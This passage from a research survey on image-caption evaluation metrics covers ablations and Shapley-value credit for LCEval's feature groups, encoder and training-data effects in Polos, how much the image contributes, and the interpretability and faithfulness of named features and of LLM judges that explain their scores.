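|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 0.409 | 0.366 | 0.052 |
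| Semantic | 0.372 | 0.387 | 0.031 |
| Syntactic | 0.298 | 0.413 | 0.005 |

The credit given to each input differs greatly between the first and last columns. The syntactic features alone reach 71% of the full metric's τ, yet removing them lowers τ by only about 1%. The three values in the first column add up to 1.079, far more than the full metric's τ, while the three losses add up to only 0.088.

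The main reason is that a caption that shares many words with a reference usually shares some of its meaning and grammar too, so each group can recover most of what the others measure. The groups also overlap by design. METEOR, which counts as lexical, accepts synonyms, and matching longer word sequences depends on word order.

The effect of adding a feature group also depends on which others are already there. Adding the syntactic features to the lexical ones lowers τ from 0.409 to 0.387, but adding them to the lexical and semantic features together raises it from 0.413 to 0.418.

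Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, account for both effects. To calculate them, one adds the groups in every possible order, records how much τ changes when each group is added, and averages the changes for each group. Sharif and colleagues did not calculate these values, but their seven results are enough to do so. The starting τ is 0, because a metric with no inputs would give every caption the same score.

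| Order of adding | Lexical | Semantic | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| lexical, semantic, syntactic | 0.409 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| lexical, syntactic, semantic | 0.409 | 0.031 | −0.022 |
| semantic, lexical, syntactic | 0.041 | 0.372 | 0.005 |
| semantic, syntactic, lexical | 0.052 | 0.372 | −0.006 |
| syntactic, lexical, semantic | 0.089 | 0.031 | 0.298 |
| syntactic, semantic, lexical | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.298 |
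| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.175** | **0.146** | **0.096** |

The averages add up to 0.418, apart from rounding. The syntactic features get 23% of the credit, compared with 71% and 1% under the other two readings.

A feature group's Shapley value does not predict the effect of removing that group. Someone deciding whether to keep the syntactic features needs to know that removing them causes a loss of 0.005. They can weigh that loss against the time saved, since these features took 60 of the 229 seconds LCEval needed to extract features from 4,000 captions. Shapley values also divide all of τ, not just the improvement over an earlier metric. Dividing only the gain over BLEU-4, which has a τ of 0.213 on this test, means subtracting a third of 0.213 from each value. This lowers the syntactic share from 23% to 12%.

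The smallest effects are too small to trust. τ ranged from 0.414 to 0.418 across three sets of word embeddings. That difference is almost as large as the one from removing the syntactic features, and Sharif and colleagues chose the best set using the same test captions.

Part of the improvement also comes from the network itself. With equal weights on all the features and no training, τ was only 0.273, lower than SPICE alone. A single trained layer raised it to 0.375, and adding the hidden layer raised it to 0.418. That last gain of 0.043 is larger than the loss from removing all the semantic features.

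#### The credit changes with the test

On the caption pairs of Pascal-50S, the metric was right 80.6% of the time with the semantic features alone and 79.3% with all three groups. The same Shapley calculation, starting from the 50% that guessing would achieve, credits 11.3 percentage points to the semantic features, 9.4 to the syntactic ones and 8.6 to the lexical ones, which drop from first place to last.

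The difference is largest for pairs of machine captions, where semantic features alone got 72.4% right and the full metric got 65.4%. On machine translations into English, the lexical features alone agreed with people better than the full metric (an average τ of 0.370 against 0.356). An ablation therefore shows what an input contributes to one test. A designer who chose inputs by their τ on Composite could make the metric worse at comparing captioners.

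### Separating the encoder from the architecture

A newer metric's improvement may also come from its encoder. To separate the encoder's effect from the architecture's, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model to the CLIP and text embeddings that Polos uses, with the same human ratings. On the three recent test sets, the linear model's τ was between 0.6 points lower and 0.2 points higher than Polos's, and no difference was significant. On the older benchmarks, the linear model was significantly better on both Flickr8k sets and worse on Composite. Polos's architecture therefore brings no consistent gain. Replacing CLIP with the newer SigLIP encoder raised the linear model's τ by 1.2 to 1.9 points on the recent sets.

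The linear model does so well partly because, like Polos, it receives the element-by-element products of the embeddings it compares. For embeddings of length 1, these products sum to the cosine similarity, so a linear model that gave them all the same weight would rank captions almost as CLIPScore does. Training can then adjust the weight of each product.

An ablation of Polos supports this explanation. When Wada and colleagues removed the products and differences, leaving only the embeddings, τ fell by 18.3 points on Composite, 15.4 on Flickr8k-Expert and 6.4 on Polaris. No other change they tested lowered τ nearly as much on Composite or Flickr8k-Expert.

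Zhang and colleagues' detailed results also make it possible to isolate the effect of the training data. The table compares models trained on Polaris or Spica, excluding samples that also occur in a test set.

| Model | Image-text encoder | Human ratings | Composite | Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | CLIP | Polaris | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Linear | SigLIP | Polaris | 59.3 | 58.3 |
| Linear | CLIP | Spica | 59.2 | 57.7 |
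| Linear | SigLIP | Spica | 62.2 | 58.9 |
| Polos | CLIP | Polaris | 58.0 | 54.9 |

On Composite, the better encoder adds 2.6 points, the larger set of ratings adds 2.5, and the two together add 5.5. Unlike LCEval's feature groups, these two changes overlap little, so the credit each receives depends little on which is added first. The Polos architecture adds a little over a point on Composite but lowers the score on Flickr8k-Expert by 2.3.

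Again, the result depends on the test set. On the Polaris test set, the SigLIP model trained on Spica scores about two points lower than the one trained on Polaris, although Spica is much larger.

Changing the encoder changes several things at once. The version of SigLIP in this comparison outputs 1,152 numbers where CLIP outputs 512, and it was trained on different data with a different objective. The comparison shows that much of a metric's τ comes from the encoder, but not what makes one encoder better than another.

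*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) found that the choice of encoder affected the ranking of text generators more than the distance formula applied to the encoder's output. The study ranked 16 generators of web text by how closely their output, taken as a collection, resembled real text, using every combination of five encoders and four distance formulas. With the encoder fixed, the four formulas ranked the generators almost identically (average Spearman correlation 0.970). Changing the encoder moved several generators many places, including ELF-M, which went from second to ninth.

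Four of the 16 generators were deliberately incoherent baselines, which probably makes the formulas agree more than they would on serious systems alone. The finding also concerns the ranking of finished generators, whereas the choice of formula can matter a great deal when a generator trains on a distance, as the MGFlow results showed for images.

### How much the image adds

Wada and colleagues trained a version of Polos without the image and measured its agreement with people, which directly answers the question Sharif and colleagues raised about the critic.

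| Version of Polos | Composite | Flickr8k-Expert | Polaris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57.6 | 56.4 | 57.8 |
| Without the image | 56.8 | 55.5 | 57.1 |
| Without the image or CLIP's text embeddings | 55.0 | 53.2 | 55.4 |
| Without the second text encoder | 56.0 | 55.0 | 57.4 |

According to this table, the image adds 0.7 to 0.9 points. (The paper's text gives losses of 0.4 points on Composite and 1.4 on Flickr8k-Expert, which do not match the table.) CLIP's text embeddings add 1.7 to 2.3 points, more than twice as much, so Wada and colleagues overstate the image's role when they call it "pivotal". Retraining alone can shift the τ of Polos on Flickr8k-Expert by more than a point, so a single comparison cannot reliably measure an effect of 0.9.

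The version without the image still benefits from images indirectly, because CLIP's text encoder learned to match captions to photographs. But this version lacks the particular photograph that the caption describes.

The small loss also does not show that the image is of little use, because on these test sets the references can replace much of what it contributes. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity between each candidate and its closest reference, using only CLIP's text embeddings. On the Polaris and Spica test sets, this similarity separated captions whose only rating was the lowest possible from all others with an AUC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Detecting the worst captions, which accounts for most of the best metrics' τ on these sets, therefore hardly requires the image.

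The image can replace the references too. On Composite, a version of PAC-S++ with a larger encoder scores 62.0 using only the image and the candidate, while Polos scores 58.8 with references.

An ablation would be more informative if it also reported τ among the captions above the lowest score. For example, when references were removed from its prompt, the InternVL3.5 judge's τ fell 1.9 points over all Polaris samples but about 3.5 points among those above the lowest score. On Flickr8k-Expert, its τ over all samples was slightly higher without references (55.9 against 55.4). Wada and colleagues reported only the overall τ for the version without the image, so the image might contribute more to ranking acceptable captions than their table suggests.

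### Retraining, masking and swapping

Wada and colleagues retrained Polos without the image, which shows how well a metric can perform without it. The network can learn to rely more on the references as it retrains, so a small drop in performance means that the image is replaceable, not that the original metric ignored it.

Masking leaves the trained metric unchanged and replaces the image embedding with a neutral value, such as zeros or the average of many images. It takes little compute and tests the metric that people use. But the network may never have received such an input, so the score could change because the input is strange rather than because useful information is missing. In Polos, for example, if the image embedding were all zeros, every product with the candidate's embedding would be 0 and every difference would equal the size of the candidate's own numbers. This problem is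 smaller for judges, since a prompt without references is still an ordinary prompt.

Swapping replaces the photograph with another real one, so each input looks normal and only the match between them is wrong. If the score barely changes, the metric is not comparing the caption with the image. In a closely related test, Cui and colleagues gave their critic human captions from other images, first from very similar images and then from a wider range. A metric may penalize a caption about a dog when the photograph shows a kitchen, but not when it shows a different dog that the caption doesn't fit.

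Their test changed the candidate, so it no longer matched either the image or the references. A critic could have detected the mismatch from the references alone. Changing only the image, while keeping the candidate and references fixed, would isolate the image's contribution.

Retraining and swapping can give opposite results for the same metric. If the references contain nearly everything the image does, retraining without the image makes the metric almost no worse, but swapping the image may still lower the scores sharply because the trained network relies on it. Retraining is the better test of whether a metric needs an input, while swapping is the better test of whether a finished metric uses it.

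### Why an ablation of τ can miss feature bias

An input can improve a metric's agreement with people on single captions and still make the metric rank two systems wrongly, so none of these methods reveals feature bias if the outcome measured is that agreement.

The hypothetical captioners A and B, introduced with the formula for feature bias, illustrate this. They name the right object equally often, but A gets more colours right and B gets more actions right. The table compares an evaluator that cannot detect colour with one that can. Both give objects five times as much weight as actions.

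| | People | Evaluator without colour | Evaluator with colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of object | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.625 |
| Weight of action | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| Weight of colour | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average score of A | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Average score of B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.675 |
| Correlation with people on single captions | – | 0.77 | 0.81 |

(The correlations rest on the same assumptions as in the earlier example.)

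In an ablation, the colour input would get credit for raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.81. But the evaluator correctly ranks B above A without colour, and reverses them when colour is added. The weight it gives colour, 0.25, is close to people's 0.2. Without colour, the evaluator makes two errors that nearly cancel: it gives too little weight to actions, which favours A, and no weight to colours, which favours B. Adding colour corrects the second error, leaving the first to put A above B.

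Ablating an input and measuring system-level correlation would address the problem more directly, but this requires many more systems than the 12 entries in the COCO challenge.

A direct test would measure the parts of the bias formula and then check its prediction:

1. Write pairs of captions that differ in one feature, such as whether they name a correct colour, and have people rate both. The average difference in their ratings gives people's weight for the feature, and the average difference in the evaluator's scores gives the evaluator's weight.
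2. Count how often each captioner's output contains the feature.
3. Predict from these figures how far the evaluator's margin between any two captioners should depart from people's margin.
4. Collect human ratings of the captioners' actual output and compare the real departures with the predicted ones.
5. Remove the image or change the encoder, retrain the evaluator, and repeat the measurements. If the departures shrink, that input contributed to the bias.

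The experiments on preference models by Bharadwaj and colleagues already cover much of the first step for chatbots' answers.

To test the 2019 warning about evaluators and captioners that detect the same image features, researchers could take several captioners built on CLIP and several built on another encoder. They would score all the captions with two evaluators that differ only in which of these encoders they use. If the CLIP-based captioners led by 0.05 under the CLIP-based evaluator and trailed by 0.02 under the other, with both sets of scores on the same scale, caption quality could not explain the 0.07 difference, because both evaluators scored the same captions. Human ratings would then show which evaluator agrees less with people. The test needs several captioners of each kind because any two captioners also differ in many ways other than their encoder.

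Polaris could supply some of the human ratings, since its captioners include two versions of BLIP with image encoders of different sizes. But the evaluators would have to be trained on other data, because training on Polaris would fit them to these captioners' output.

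## Named features, encoder features and the trust each deserves

An ablation measures how much an input contributes but does not show what the input represents. It therefore does not resolve the last objection Sharif and colleagues raised against the 2018 critic, that its features are hard to interpret.

### Two parts of interpretability

A metric is interpretable to the extent that its users know how each feature is computed and how it affects the score. BLEU-1, the version of BLEU that counts single words, meets both conditions. Take the reference "a man is riding a brown horse" and the candidate "a man rides a horse". Four of the candidate's five words occur in the reference, which gives 0.8. The penalty for being two words short multiplies this by $e^{1-7/5} = 0.67$, so the score is 0.54. Users can also tell without running a test that "a brown man is riding a horse" would get a perfect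 1, since it has the same seven words as the reference.

LCEval only partly meets the conditions. Most of its inputs follow a stated rule, but two rely on word embeddings, and the 300 numbers in each embedding have no labels. The network then combines all the inputs, so increasing one input can raise one caption's score and lower another's.

EnsembEval, a metric by Berger and colleagues, is a weighted sum of nine other metrics. Its weights are published, but the largest belong to opaque metrics built on encoders, such as Polos (0.55). The weights can also be misleading, because several of the nine metrics measure much the same thing. CIDEr's weight is −0.15, for example, but this does not mean that people dislike captions resembling the references. Berger and colleagues think the negative weights offset the redundancy among the metrics.

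*FLEUR* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2024) uses "explainable" differently, to mean that a metric can give reasons for its score in sentences. By that definition, FLEUR, a prompted vision-language model, is explainable and CIDEr is not. The two-part definition reverses this, because CIDEr's rule determines its score, while the reasons a model writes may have little to do with the score it gave.

### The argument for named features

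The argument has three premises:

1. Users can see what the metric rewards.
2. This helps them find its faults.
3. Once they have found a fault, they can mend it by changing the features.

The brown man example supports the first two. In a real case, LCEval's accuracy on the Pascal-50S caption pairs rose from 74.0% with one reference to 80.4% with 12, then declined as more were added. Sharif and colleagues could point to a likely reason for the decline. Some inputs use only the reference most similar to the candidate, so each added reference is another chance of matching a poor one. Knowing this rule also suggests remedies, such as averaging over the references, which they began to test.

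A second case, from Sharif and colleagues, is less clear. They tested whether metrics score a correct caption above an altered version of it. In one task they replaced the person, for example changing "a single man" at a busy bar to "a woman". In another they replaced the scene, and in a third they kept only the phrase for the person. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Metric | Person replaced | Scene replaced | Only the person kept |
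|---|---|---|---|
| NNEval | 90.2 | 91.8 | 85.8 |
| LCEval, all inputs | 81.2 | 85.9 | 92.1 |
| LCEval, semantic inputs only | 86.3 | 78.5 | 84.8 |
| LCEval, lexical inputs only | 60.1 | 80.1 | 94.8 |
| BLEU-1 | 84.9 | 78.1 | 87.5 |
| CIDEr | 89.9 | 95.0 | 73.3 |

LCEval did worse than its predecessor, NNEval, on captions with the wrong person or scene. Sharif and colleagues compared the two metrics' inputs and suspected that the drop came from two that NNEval lacks, the average word embedding and the share of a reference's words found in the candidate. Both reward a caption for containing the right words, regardless of order.

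The inputs make this diagnosis plausible, but it does not fit the task well, because replacing "man" with "woman" in a caption does not change the word order. A measure based on all the words of a caption may change too little when one of them is wrong.

The results also suggest that the network is at fault. BLEU-1, BLEU-4, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr were each at least 83% accurate when the person was replaced. LCEval's lexical inputs are largely these measures or similar ones, yet the network trained on them was only 60.1% accurate. It had learned to tell human captions from machine captions, and may have come to treat some kinds of overlap as a sign of a machine. If so, the fault lies in how the network combines its inputs, which readers cannot tell from the inputs' names. Retraining LCEval without the two suspected inputs would help show which explanation is right.

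Fixing the fault is also complicated. Word matching probably helped LCEval beat NNEval on the task where only the person was kept, so removing it could worsen LCEval's performance there. Sharif and colleagues also suggested adding altered captions to the training data. Cui and colleagues had already done this for their 2018 critic, whose features have no names, after noticing that the critic gave high scores to random words. Named features can help developers decide where to look for a fault, but developers can also find and reduce faults by testing how a metric behaves.

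### Exploitable rules and better agreement

A metric with a stated rule can still be exploited. When researchers trained a captioner to raise its SPICE score, it wrote long captions with repeated clauses. SPICE ignores grammar, so a clumsy extra clause can earn credit if it mentions something also in the references. The captioners trained on CLIPScore failed in much the same way. SPICE's rule makes the failure easier to explain and suggests combining SPICE with a measure that accounts for word order as a partial remedy. Sharif and colleagues cite a study in which training on SPIDEr, a combination of SPICE and CIDEr, gave better captions than training on either alone.

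The other main objection is that metrics built on encoders usually agree better with human judgments. Berger and colleagues ran all the metrics in the next table themselves, which avoids the differences in procedure that make published figures hard to compare. The THumB column gives Pearson's correlation, times 100, with ratings of captions for 500 COCO images. The Polaris column gives τ times 100. The last two columns give the percentage of pairs in which the metric preferred the better caption. In one, people chose between two correct human captions from Pascal-50S. In the other, the better caption is a machine caption that a person corrected.

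| Metric | THumB | Polaris | Two correct human captions | Machine caption and its correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 19.5 | 45.4 | 62.8 | 56.0 |
| CIDEr | 22.4 | 52.1 | 65.6 | 54.3 |
| SPICE | 21.0 | 50.9 | 61.2 | 67.6 |
| CLIPScore | 31.9 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 80.8 |
| Polos | 43.4 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 73.0 |
| EnsembEval | 46.6 | 58.8 | 68.7 | 81.4 |

The results for corrections are the most relevant to trust, because they show whether a metric gives a caption a higher score once an error is fixed. BLEU-1 and CIDEr do only slightly better than guessing, while CLIPScore scores the corrected caption higher four times out of five. The survey *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* reports a similar pattern on FOIL, a test in which one caption of each pair mentions an object that is not in the image. SPICE scored the right caption higher in 75.5% of pairs, CLIPScore in 87.2%,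 Polos in 93.3% and FLEUR in 96.8%.

CIDEr slightly outperforms CLIPScore on Polaris, and BLEU-1 outperforms it on pairs of correct human captions in Pascal-50S. The BLEU-1 result is partly because the Pascal-50S judges saw a reference caption instead of the image and chose the candidate more similar to it, which favors a metric that compares captions with references.

Zhang and colleagues found a stronger exception on the Polaris, Nebula and Spica test sets, where BLEU-1 outperformed CLIPScore among acceptable captions. This is weaker evidence for named features than it appears, because the lead mostly or entirely disappears when CLIPScore is also given references.

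The exception does not extend to the older benchmarks. Among Flickr8k-Expert captions above the lowest score, BLEU-1 has a τ of 27.9, while CLIPScore and every other ranked metric not based on word overlap have at least 42. On Composite, the figures are 29.0 and at least 43. This is probably because many Flickr8k captions above the lowest score still belong to another image and fit only partly, so the task is still mostly to match captions to images.

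### Judges that explain their ratings

A judge that explains its scores might also agree well with human ratings. FLEUR gives the vision-language model LLaVA an image, a caption and a scale from 0.0 (the caption does not describe the image at all) to 1.0 (the caption describes it accurately and clearly). The user asks for an explanation only after the model has given a score, with a second prompt: "Why? Tell me the reason."

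The explanation therefore cannot have influenced the score. It could still be accurate, since the same network produces both, but the procedure does not ensure this.

Such explanations can still expose faults. CLAIR, which never receives the image, gave only 0.2 to a correct caption about a surfer dressed in black. Its explanation contrasted the black with the blue surfboard in the references, so the cause of the error is fairly obvious. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) describes a judge that scored interpretations of what people had said. Its explanations often cited information "not explicitly stated" as a fault, which helped the researchers see that it penalised inferences that people accepted. There was also independent evidence of both faults, from the photograph in the first case and human ratings in the second.

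EXPERT, the judge by Kim and colleagues, explains its score in terms of fluency, relevance and descriptiveness. Like FLEUR, it produces the score first, so users can skip the explanation to save time. People provided the scores it was trained on, but GPT-4o wrote the explanations. EXPERT therefore learned to write plausible justifications for human scores, which is different from learning to report how it reached its own.

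Four annotators rated EXPERT's and FLEUR's explanations of 100 Flickr8k captions for consistency with the score, factual accuracy and informativeness. EXPERT did better on all three. In one example from the paper, people gave the unfinished caption "A baby laying on a bed with a blue" a score of 0.20. FLEUR gave it 0.59, and its explanation criticised the caption for calling the bed blue, although the caption does not describe the bed that way. EXPERT gave it 0.43, and its explanation pointed out that the sentence breaks off.

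An explanation can have all three qualities and still not name what set the score. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found a large gap of this kind in explanations of why a request had been denied. Three language-model judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a high rating for correct reasons. But these ratings were only slightly better than guessing at identifying which explanations named facts that would reverse the decision if changed (an AUC of 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing). The denials had several reasons, so an explanation could name a true one and leave out another that was enough to block the request.

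The judges did better when asked whether changing exactly the named facts would reverse the decision. GPT-6 Luna reached an AUC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. Kim and colleagues' annotators did not answer a question like this, which for captions would be whether correcting the fault named in the explanation would raise the score.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests whether irrelevant labels affect the reasons a judge gives. In most of the experiments, one model wrote two paraphrased summaries of a document, so that neither was better. Five small open models then compared the two, with and without labels naming the kind of system that had supposedly written each.

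Misleading labels changed the explanations even when the verdict stayed the same, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Tapwal and colleagues report an average change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, the two explanations' embeddings would have to point in largely opposite directions to produce that figure, which is unlikely for two comments on the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. An explanation may also be worded differently but still give the same reason.

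Their remedy reverses FLEUR's order by having the judge write notes before it scores. The notes cover each summary and include supporting quotations, and the judge cannot edit them later. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone and ranks them by score. In one test, the judges saw false labels and then the true ones. Judges that gave a verdict directly changed it in 76% to 85% of cases, compared with 5% to 22% for judges with locked notes.

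Part of this stability comes from ties. With no labels, the judges with locked notes declared 82% to 94% of the near-identical pairs equal, while the direct judges almost never did. A tie was the right answer here, but the result is weaker evidence about summaries of unequal quality. Listing criteria before the verdict was not enough to make judges stable. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, judges with such a list changed their explanations more than judges without one. The study gives no confidence intervals, and its results may not hold for larger judges evaluating captions.

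### Scores built from separate questions

Another approach breaks the score into questions whose answers users can check. QACE, a 2021 metric described in a survey by Berger and colleagues, generates questions from the candidate caption and has a question-answering model answer them from the image or from a reference. For the caption "a brown dog on a sofa", one question might be "What colour is the dog?" If the answer from the image is "black", the caption loses credit, and the user can see why.

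For a score of this kind, the list of answers shows exactly how the score was calculated. The remaining uncertainty is in the questions and the model that answers them. Questions based on the candidate caption cannot reveal what it leaves out, so a caption as brief as "a dog" could score very well. VDC-Score bases its questions on the reference caption instead, which reveals omissions, but only of things the reference mentions. The answering model is usually an encoder-based network, so users can check whether an answer is right but not what the model based it on.

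A simpler version has a judge rate different qualities separately. *VELA* (2025), which concerns long captions, uses one prompt for relevance and another for fluency, each with an instruction to ignore the other quality and print only a number. Each rating is named for a quality, but it comes with no explanation, so a reader can't see why the judge chose that number.

A further test in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* shows that separate prompts matter. GPT-6 Luna rated 700 explanations on several questions in a single prompt, then rated them again with one question per prompt. With separate prompts, its ratings of overall quality became worse at identifying explanations whose named facts would reverse the decision, and the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.89. The AUC for the direct question about the outcome stayed about the same (0.96 and 0.97). Some of the quality rating's apparent strength had come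 from the question before it. A score that claims to measure several qualities separately should therefore collect each answer in a fresh prompt.

### Looking inside an encoder

Tools can also reveal something about features without names. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, start from the embedding of a real photograph and generate a new image with nearly the same embedding. An image generator removes noise step by step. At each step the tool estimates the finished image, computes its embedding, and adjusts the process to reduce the distance from the target:

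$$\lVert f(\hat{x}) - f_s \rVert^2$$

Here $f(\hat{x})$ is the embedding of the estimated image and $f_s$ is the target embedding. The remaining distance between them is a check on the method, since a large distance would mean that the generated image reveals little about the target embedding.

Shirahama and colleagues applied this to 200 photographs and a version of CLIP. One generated image acceptably matched a photograph of a bedroom. Another lacked a rocking chair, one of the main objects in the original, and a generated wolf was malformed. If the embeddings match closely enough, a metric that relies on them can hardly distinguish the image with the chair from the one without it.

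Such a picture could mean that the encoder discarded the chair, or that the search found an unusual image that the encoder represents incorrectly. Both would be weaknesses, but they would need different fixes. The version of CLIP was also not the one usually used in CLIPScore. The tool shows what an embedding contains, but not how much weight a metric gives to that content.

The heat maps of FID are a better example of how to use such tools, because they led to a prediction about the score that a separate experiment confirmed.

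### What a user can ask for

Different kinds of metric leave different things unknown, so the evidence worth asking for also differs.

| Kind of metric | What a user can inspect | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | the whole rule | agreement with people on acceptable captions, and results with other references |
| Named features and a trained network | the rule for most inputs | tests that change one detail, and retraining without suspect inputs |
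| Embedding similarity or regression on embeddings | the formula or architecture | the same tests of single details, results on unfamiliar images, a check for duplicated samples, and scores from an unrelated encoder |
| Explaining judge | the prompt and the stated reasons | evidence that the stated reasons affect the score, and results on captions from related models |
| Separate questions | each question and answer | the accuracy of the answers, and a check for important omissions |

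Most users could test whether a judge's explanations reflect what affects its scores. They could take 100 captions for which the judge names a single fault and have someone write two new versions of each, one that corrects only that fault and one that makes an equally small change elsewhere. The judge would then score the original captions and both new versions without seeing its earlier explanations. If correcting the fault raises the score clearly more than the other change does, the explanations are informative about what the judge responds to. If both changes have about the same effect, users should not treat the explanations as evidence of what affects the score, and should rely on the judge's measured agreement with people instead.
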